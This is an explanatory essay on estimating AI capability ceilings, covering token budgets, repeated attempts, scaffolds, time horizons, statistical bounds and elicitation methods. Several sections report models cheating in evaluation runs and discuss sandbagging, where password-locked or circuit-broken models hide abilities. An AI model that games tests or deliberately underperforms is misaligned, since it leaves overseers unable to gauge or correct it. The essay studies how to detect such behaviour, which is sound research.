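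The test for flatness is also sensitive to single successes on small benchmarks. With five runs on each of 12 FrontierMath problems, one late success adds 1.7 points and raises g to about 5.5, which is enough for the curve to count as still rising. Even a convincingly flat curve describes only one way of running the model, and a different scaffold might make it rise again. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a conservative lower bound.

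### New tasks or steadier success

McFadyen and colleagues separated three of the ways a newer model can beat an older one: reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky one-off successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

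They then estimated how reach, reliability and efficiency changed between the oldest and newest models on tasks of average difficulty. Reach grew on all six benchmarks, by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking challenges and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. Efficiency improved most on the hacking challenges, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. That comparison includes harder tasks that only newer models could solve. On the tasks that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

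Much of newer models' progress consists of solving harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, so a small token budget can hide it. A small budget would be enough if newer models mostly solved the same tasks with fewer tokens. An evaluator who keeps last year's budget to make scores comparable may underestimate this year's model more than they underestimated last year's.

AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Someone with access to several generations of models can pick the best one for each task, so their ceiling may be higher than that of any single model.

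### Ten tries at 10%

Low reliability is less of an obstacle for someone who can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. With 29 tries, the chance rises above 95%.

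The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it on an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, those 25 runs would raise its score to 1 − 0.95^25 = 72%, compared with 30% for the one long run. But if it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, its score stays at 5% however many short runs it gets.

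Short runs are useless for a task that needs more tokens than they allow. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were first solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On such a task, p is close to zero for a 2-million-token run, so repeating the run hardly helps.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones by splitting each benchmark's full budget into ten equal parts and counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs succeeded. With splitting, the average rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models tended to benefit less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. An evaluator looking for a ceiling should try both, since the better choice depends on the task and the model.

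Repeated attempts cost money, though often not much. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, so a task solved in one run out of ten would cost about $100 per success. AISI and its partner, the security company Irregular, found that cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed, and later rises, because long runs waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a criminal with many possible targets. Someone determined to break into one particular system would pay for longer runs, so a defender of that system should care more about the highest success rate those runs can reach.

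Attempts at a maths problem can reasonably be treated as independent because the problem doesn't change between tries, but this assumption is usually wrong when a person is involved. If a café's agent sent ten differently worded requests to one supplier, the supplier would remember the earlier ones and probably become less generous. In S(m, e, r), each attempt changes r. A test that resets a simulated supplier after every refusal measures the agent's chances with ten separate suppliers who have never dealt with it. To measure its chances with one supplier, the evaluator would have to let the simulated supplier keep its memory and count all ten requests as a single attempt.

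### Picking out the success

The formula counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. This makes no difference to someone guessing a password, because the right guess opens the account, but it matters a great deal to a patient who has ten different diagnoses and can't tell which one is correct.

McFadyen and colleagues gave a run credit if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no feedback and might have later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. It therefore seems worth reporting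 both how often a right answer appears and how often the user would end up with it.

A faulty checker can inflate the result of repeated attempts. If it accepts a bad answer with probability q, the chance that it accepts at least one of k bad answers is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 5%, ten bad answers have a 40% chance of producing a false success. McFadyen and colleagues used an older language model to grade Humanity's Last Exam, so they had two stronger models re-mark a sample. The original grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, an error rate that would inflate the result of ten attempts by about half a percentage point.

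McFadyen and colleagues make a less convincing case for HealthBench, where some of the 28-point gain from splitting the budget is probably noise. In a re-marked sample, about 17% of the original grader's scores were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and a similar share were too low by the same amount. They argue that these errors cancel. That is true of average scores, but this comparison counted a task as solved if any of ten runs passed a threshold, so each extra run was another chance for a weak answer to pass because it was scored too high.

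Feedback can also change which answers a model produces. On Humanity's Last Exam, about a quarter of first answers were correct with or without feedback. Resubmission added 9.3 points without feedback, for a final score of about 33%, and 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, for a final score of about 50%. Any correct answer earned credit in either case, so the difference can't come from choosing better among the answers produced. Feedback seems to have kept the models searching. Without it, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, while a model told that its answer was wrong had a reason to try another.

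The effect was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

The feedback on Humanity's Last Exam came from the answer key, which someone who needed the answers wouldn't have. The higher score is realistic only where something outside the model can check its work, such as software tests or a program that verifies proofs. A checker supplied by the user is part of elicitation, but feedback from someone else belongs in r, and that person may be able to withhold it. For example, a fraudulent agent's next refund claim is more likely to succeed if the clerk explains why the last one failed than if the clerk simply refuses it.

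### What a scaffold does

All of these runs used one simple scaffold of a type called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Suppose an agent has to find out which of the bridges in an attached spreadsheet is the oldest. The scaffold would handle the task roughly as follows:

1. It sends the model the question, some general instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes a short plan and a command to open the spreadsheet.
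3. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the result, or the error message, to the record.
4. It sends the whole record back to the model, which might now write a command to search the web for the first bridge.
5. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

How a scaffold handles each step can decide whether the model succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold stopped any command that ran for more than three minutes and let the model continue from the error. A scaffold without such a limit might hang for the rest of the run. When the record becomes too long, one scaffold may summarise it while another deletes the oldest part, which could include the list of bridges. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the resulting failure from a lack of ability.

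Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the choice of scaffold matters. GAIA is a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and many of its questions require browsing the web or reading files. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, with three attempts per question and three scaffolds. The scaffolds were the ReAct loop, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one copy of the model broke the task into parts, another carried them out and a third reviewed the progress. In planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then followed it in a fresh conversation.

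On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 20 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. The two more elaborate scaffolds beat ReAct for the Claude models on the harder questions, but Planner-Actor-Rater did not beat it for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Gemini did best with planner-then-executor, and that pairing was also the cheapest in the study.

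The largest reported gap was 28 points, for Opus on the harder questions, but that figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault. The fault affected many of the Claude runs, mostly under the two elaborate scaffolds. If the crashes count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Neither figure is clearly right. Counting crashes as failures lowers the scaffold's score for a fault elsewhere, but excluding them could inflate its score if crashes were more common on difficult questions.

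The comparison between scaffolds mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, because ReAct had a different set of tools, including a web browser where the other two had a search tool. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, although many users would leave it on. And because the gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, chance would produce some gap even if all three scaffolds were equally good. I would not read much into the 6-point gap for GPT-5.5, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points.

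Starace cites two similar findings. One set of forecasters reported that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks on a software benchmark with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. A study of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks found that changing the scaffold made exact scores hard to predict but left the ranking of systems fairly stable. One decent scaffold may therefore be enough for a buyer who only wants the better of two models. Measuring a ceiling requires an exact score, so an evaluator has to search for a good scaffold separately for each model.

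### Whose capability is it?

Starace used the same model in every role because mixing models would have made it impossible to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the extra model. Outside a controlled experiment, someone could ask a strong model to design a scaffold for a weaker one. If the weaker model's score then rose from 30% to 55%, it wouldn't be obvious which model's capability the 25-point gain reflects.

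If the scaffold contains only general advice, such as a rule to check every calculation twice, the gain looks like ordinary elicitation. Human engineers write scaffolds too, and evaluators don't subtract the engineers' contribution from the model's score. But a scaffold could contain the solution to the hardest part of the task, and then the weaker model is mostly copying. An evaluator can check for this by testing the scaffold on tasks its designer never saw, and by running it with a model that is much weaker still. If that model scores 50%, the scaffold accounts for most of the score, and the evaluator can subtract the 50% as a baseline, just as with the trivial agent that sends every supplier a fixed message.

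If the strong model instead stays available to answer questions during the task, its choices affect the outcome. It then counts either as one of the other participants or as part of a larger system under test. Calling the result the weaker model's score would be misleading, because the score would fall as soon as the strong model stopped helping.

When judging risk, who can use a scaffold matters more than who deserves credit for the results. Once a scaffold is built, people can share it and use it without its designer. The ceiling of a model that anyone can download may therefore rise long after its release, even if its developer changes nothing. Someone deciding whether to release such a model should include in e the scaffolds that stronger models could plausibly write for it and the fine-tuning that outsiders could do.

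### Time horizons

Token budgets and scaffolds also affect time horizons, which are among the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, first estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's successes and failures. Such a curve can take this form:

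P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and a is the steepness of the curve. This is the earlier capability formula from educational testing, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/a), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when a is 1.

The successes and failures that determine h depend on the token budget, which the formula leaves out. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Token use rose with human time t, roughly as t to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a high time horizon depends on those tasks.

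AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research found a similar pattern with a 50% horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

These gains are large but smaller than token requirements alone would predict. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would extend the horizon at least twentyfold under AISI's power law. The horizon rose about sevenfold, so the models must also fail long tasks for other reasons.

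The exact time horizons are uncertain. The longest task in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The post also reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of those six long tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about 2 hours at that budget. Failures on shorter tasks may have pulled the curve down.

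AISI chose the 2.5-million-token limit deliberately. With no limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. The low limit and a simple scaffold kept the test usable and made models from different years comparable. That is a reasonable choice for tracking a trend, but the resulting number isn't a ceiling because it understates what the models could do.

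The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the most recent year, it found that progress was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A government that plans its defences around the slower trend could have much less time than it expects if attackers can use the larger budget.

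The effect of scaffolds on METR's horizons for software tasks is less clear. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest, and that it treats its published horizons as lower bounds. But when METR (2026) moved to new evaluation software in January and enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, most of the shift in horizons came from the new tasks and from chance, and only a small share came from the change of software. The large scaffold effects on GAIA may therefore not carry over to METR's tests.

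*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In METR's original plot, the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months. The update also finds that models are stronger at coding, where a program can check the answers, than at work that depends on judgment. Checkable answers also make repeated attempts and feedback effective, so better elicitation is most likely to raise the measured horizon further on coding tasks.

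In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A model can't run a test to check whether such a design is good. It could produce a hundred designs, but a researcher would still have to read them to find the best one. If the researcher also commented on drafts, the result would depend partly on how good those comments were.

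## Can testing show that a system cannot do something?

METR's researchers saw no useful design among the AI evaluations that models wrote for them, but this doesn't prove that the models couldn't produce one. A single useful design would have proved that they could, but a model may fail only because the evaluator hasn't found the right way to bring the ability out.

Evaluators have to check successes as well as failures. In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The model had cheated in some apparently successful runs, and counting those runs as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Some other runs failed because the tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

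Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current methods can't establish upper bounds on capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best way to elicit them. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one security benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but it is still easy to underestimate a model in this way. Barnett and Thiergart add that testing a system's component skills separately doesn't solve the problem, because a system that narrowly fails at every component might pick up what it lacks from the material it reads during the full task.

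*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general reason. Suppose a model gives the same verdict on two X-rays, only one of which shows a fracture. It may be unable to tell them apart, or it may be able to but answer as if it can't. A test based only on the model's answers can't distinguish these cases. Mahran proves that such tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can distinguish, but not an upper bound unless the evaluator assumes that the model is cooperating. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's condition that the model must be trying. Mahran counts a fine-tuned model as a different system, so the proof doesn't settle whether training could bring out the ability.

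One reply is that safety decisions rarely require proof. Nobody can prove that a lift cable will never snap, but engineers can estimate its strength and set the permitted load well below it. Evaluators could similarly estimate a range for what good elicitation would achieve, and require precautions if the top of that range crosses an agreed threshold. This standard seems right to me, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett and Thiergart, because engineers have broken many cables in testing, while evaluators have few cases in which they later learned how capable a model really was.

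### What 59 failures rule out

Statistics can supply part of that range. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 59 independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each would all fail only 4.9% of the time, since 0.95^59 = 0.0485. An evaluator who sees no successes in 59 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%. For any other success rate p, the required number of failures n is

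n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

A success rate below 5% may still be too high if users can keep trying. At a 4.9% success rate, someone with 100 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that a user with k attempts has less than a 5% chance of any success, an evaluator needs about 58.4 × k failures in a row, or 5,841 if k is 100.

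Repeating the same few tasks also provides less evidence than it seems. METR runs each task six times, so ten tasks yield 60 results. But when GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Sixty failures on ten tasks may therefore provide little more evidence than ten independent failures, which would only put the success rate below 26%.

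Above all, the bound covers only what the evaluator sampled. In S(m, e, r), an evaluator can often sample r, the behaviour of other people. If an agent asks 59 randomly chosen shop clerks for a refund it isn't entitled to and all of them refuse, the evaluator can bound the agent's average success rate among clerks like these. The result is much weaker evidence about a fraudster who knows how to find the most trusting 2% of clerks. It provides no evidence about other elicitation methods, because nobody can draw a random sample from the prompts and scaffolds that people will invent next year. To cover those, the evaluator needs an argument that real users won't do much better than the testers did.

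### From a test to a bound on harm

Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, 2025) sets out what such an argument requires. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The procedure has four steps, each with its own assumption. The table applies them to an invented case in which a developer wants to know how much money shops could lose to false refund claims that its model writes.

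| Step | Refund example | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk metric | Money lost to false claims each month | The metric captures the harm that matters | Fraudsters use the model to forge receipts and sell them |
| Build a proxy task | Win refunds from clerks in a mock shop | The mock shop is at least as easy to cheat as a real one | The clerks know it is a test and are unusually careful |
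| Elicit | Testers spend a month improving the model's claims | The testers do at least as well as real fraudsters | Fraudsters know tricks that the testers don't |
| Extrapolate | Use the test results to estimate monthly losses | Real conditions are no more favourable to the model | Fraudsters send far more claims than the developer expected |

In Redwood Research's description of the elicitation step, the developer replaces each person or model it can't trust with a "bounding adversary", a tester or test model that is at least as dangerous. If the replacement can't cause serious harm, the original presumably can't either.

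Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a malicious user could get out of a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do after release, when inputs that the test didn't include could bring out dangerous behaviour.

Human-bounding elicitation is easier to assess because it mostly requires comparing labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle bound misuse in this way, because it only has to cover what humans can elicit, but they doubt that evaluators currently meet the conditions. A state may have more money and expertise than any team of testers, and its exact abilities are secret. Testers can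 often fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, which attackers cannot, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). If the developer publishes the weights, attackers have much the same access as testers.

This substitution covers the people who use the model, but the refund test also needs clerks. A safe stand-in for a clerk must be at least as easy to fool as a real one, so a shop's most experienced staff would be a poor choice, even if they make the test look rigorous. If the clerks in the test are unusually suspicious, a developer could underestimate the losses even with excellent fraudsters.

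METR's experience somewhat supports the extrapolation step, at least for autonomous work. METR treats scores on software benchmarks as rough upper bounds on real performance because agents have usually done worse in messier settings. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. However, this evidence is from 2025 and comes mainly from tasks in settings less orderly than a benchmark. A real task could also be easier than the test if, for example, it involves a gullible clerk.

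### When the model itself is the uncertainty

Generalization-bounding elicitation has to account for every plausible reason a model might do worse in a test than after release. The simplest method is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. This works if developers have listed the ways the model might underperform, if helpful-only training has removed most of them, and if those that remain are unlikely.

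Reluctance to do harmful tasks would probably appear throughout such training, so developers can train it away. An obstacle that affects only a few tasks might never come up during it. Redwood Research lists deliberate underperformance among the possible obstacles. It also lists imitation, because a model that has learned to imitate people may approach a task as a person would, even if it could do better another way.

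The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and then test it on similar tasks. For this to work, whatever holds the model back in the test has to hold it back in training too. That is hard to ensure with little data. If a developer has ten tasks and uses five for training, an obstacle that affects only one task may fall in the test half, where training can't remove it.

The training also has to reward better performance. Human demonstrations can do this only if people perform the task at least as well as the model could. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may be no examples to train on for an ability no human has, such as finding a new kind of security flaw. Reinforcement learning rewards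 good results instead of imitation, so it can work without demonstrations if someone can recognise a good result and the model tries the right strategies often enough.

Finally, the training has to work. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Some abilities may also be impossible to teach with a short course of training. For example, a model might be able to learn from experience over a month of work because it generalized from shorter tasks, and developers might have no way to train that skill directly.

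### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can test an elicitation method by hiding an ability they know a model has. They train the model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. A researcher then uses the method to try to restore good answers without the password. The model's score with the password shows how much ability there was to recover.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to elicit hidden capabilities, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too when someone could judge the answers, but it was less reliable.

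*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the test harder by adding a second kind of model. It trained this model to give bad answers without the password and also changed its internal representations with a technique called circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques tended to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

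In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the same two kinds of model. They used a base version of a Mistral model, which had only learned to predict text, and an instruct version, which had further training to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy they reported for each technique without the password.

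| Technique | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
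| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

The last row is the new method. Attention heads are components that combine information from different parts of the input. Niyigaba and colleagues compared which heads tended to be active together when the model did well and when it did badly, and picked out the heads whose connections had weakened most. They then trained small adjustments to only those heads. For the password-locked models, they found the heads without using the password, as a real evaluator would have to.

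No technique was best on all four models. An evaluator who only put solved examples in the prompt would have reported 27% for a model that reached 61% when the evaluator wrote the start of its reply. Results from fine-tuning the whole model also varied widely. Across five trials on the locked base model, scores averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points. In a separate test on a Qwen model instructed to answer wrongly, the standard deviation on one set of science questions was 32 points. Both tests used only four demonstrations, and the spread narrowed with more. An evaluator should therefore try several techniques, repeat the training, keep the best model and test it on fresh questions so that a lucky score doesn't count.

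The results are less encouraging than those reported a year earlier in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In that study, training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability, whereas prompting was unreliable. How much training a model needs probably depends on how the ability was hidden. Demonstrations from other tasks did not help, so the finding that a narrow set of demonstrations is often enough doesn't seem to hold generally.

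Taylor and colleagues found that some ordinary models also improved after the same training. This made it harder to identify the models that were hiding abilities, which was the study's main purpose. Even with training allowed, the testers classified only two of five models correctly. The reason for a higher score matters much less to an evaluator estimating a ceiling, because the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model had been hiding abilities.

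These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability hidden by training may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds for other reasons. Redwood Research identifies a more basic limitation, which is that researchers can only check whether a technique recovers performance they already know about. If nobody has ever observed an ability, researchers have no password that would reveal the performance they should be trying to recover.

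### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Suppose a model scores 10% on a task before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. The training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose telling these apart by measuring how much useful information the model absorbed from the training data.

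The measure relies on a standard link between prediction and information. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of q, that answer costs −log₂ q bits. An answer the model considered 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one it considered 10% likely costs about 3.3 bits. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost once training is over:

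EDL = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) − n × L

Here cᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th training answer, n is the number of training examples, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer using the fully trained model. Suppose four training answers take 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and new answers take 0.5 bits each after training. The EDL is 11 − 4 × 0.5 = 9 bits. If the training answers were random, the model could memorise them but would get no better at predicting new ones, and the expected EDL would be zero.

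A few bits of information can be enough to reveal an ability a model already has, but teaching it a new one usually takes much more. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already add, one example shows it which kind of answer to give. But if a model has to learn 50 separate concepts for a task, and each example illustrates one of them at random, it needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until it has seen most of them, each new example can be more useful than the last.

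The information gained per example should therefore fall steadily as the dataset grows if training reveals an ability the model already has, but it can rise at first if training teaches a new one. Learning the required answer format can produce a misleading early drop, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The best evidence that EDL measures prior knowledge comes from an experiment in which researchers first trained models on a relevant skill, such as multiplication. Training on a later task, which had previously looked like teaching, then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so this factor may not carry over to the largest models.

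Related studies have found similar results. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance if the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) recovered up to half of a performance gap by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested tendencies instead of abilities. Google's Gemma 3 model, which already had a hidden tendency to express distress, learned to do so when only 5% of the trainable parameters could change. It needed at least 25% to learn unrelated habits, such as mentioning birds in almost every sentence.

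Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, the ability counts towards the ceiling in S(m, e, r), because fine-tuning is part of e. The distinction affects who can reach that ceiling. If one example unlocks a dangerous ability, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can get it. If the model has to learn the ability from thousands of expert examples, far fewer people can obtain the data, and many of them may already have the ability themselves.

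However, EDL can't show that an ability is absent. Its value depends on the training method, so if training fails to improve the model's predictions, EDL stays near zero whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluator chose a bad method. The theory so far also covers only training on examples with known answers. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether the early pattern of EDL could predict the highest score that further training would reach. If it could, evaluators could estimate a ceiling without reaching it.

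### When a bound expires

Redwood Research restricts most of its argument to fixed deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Real deployments rarely stay fixed, because users share better prompts, researchers publish new training methods, and someone builds a scaffold that the original testers never tried. A hundred contractors may closely approximate what criminals can do in a given month, but no team can reproduce everything the whole research community will invent over the next five years.

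Like a population value, the bound can also stop holding because other people change their behaviour. If shops start approving small refunds automatically, the same claims from the same model will succeed more often.

Evaluators usually treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeat the test at intervals, each time with the latest elicitation methods and updated information about the people involved. This works best if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad result. If the weights are public, the developer can't take the model back, so the first bound needs a much larger margin.

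How long a margin lasts depends on the rate of progress. If a measure such as the time horizon currently stands at h, doubles every d months and becomes worrying at H, the time left is

T = d × log₂(H / h)

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered horizons below 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. That margin would last about 12 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or about seven months if it doubled every four. The next test has to come well before the margin runs out, because developers need time to act on the result.

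METR's own forecast combined many plausible estimates of the model's current horizon with many plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also allowed for OpenAI possibly having had similar models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the results, used as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR added a margin for other reasonable projection methods and concluded that most would give a horizon below 20 hours.

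This forecast is a good example of a probabilistic bound because it has a number, a date and stated assumptions. METR assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. It also relied on, but did not independently verify, OpenAI's assurances that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months, so it had little evidence of how often its worst-case estimates held.

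Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of forecasts that rely on warning signs, in which a weaker version of a dangerous ability appears early enough for developers to respond. The full ability could follow the weaker one in less time than the interval between tests, or a single improvement in elicitation could bring out both at once. More frequent testing helps only in the first case.

A test can also reach the limit of what it can measure before the bound expires. To find that limit for its own tasks, METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR therefore couldn't have used the same tasks to determine reliably whether a model had crossed the 20-hour line, and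 would have needed longer tasks before any model reached it.

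## How is strength measured against opponents who adapt?

A time horizon can measure ability on programming tasks because a task stays equally hard however many models attempt it. An opponent in a game can adapt and become harder to beat. A poker player who notices that a rival never bluffs will play the next hand differently, so the rival's results depend on what the player has learned. Games are still useful for studying this problem because their rules are exact and computers can play thousands of matches. In small games, researchers can also calculate the worst result that any opponent could inflict on a given strategy.

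### Ratings and the pool behind them

Chess and Go players usually compare their strength with Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who devised them for chess. Each player has a rating r, and the system predicts the chance that player i beats player j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings should each win half their games. A lead of 200 points implies a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points implies 91%. After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

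new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. When K is 32, a favourite with a 76% chance of winning gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses.

The prediction uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating of 2,000 is meaningful only within its own pool of players. It also assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C. If rock, paper and scissors were players, they would all get the same rating, and the system would predict an even match between any two of them, although one always beats the other.

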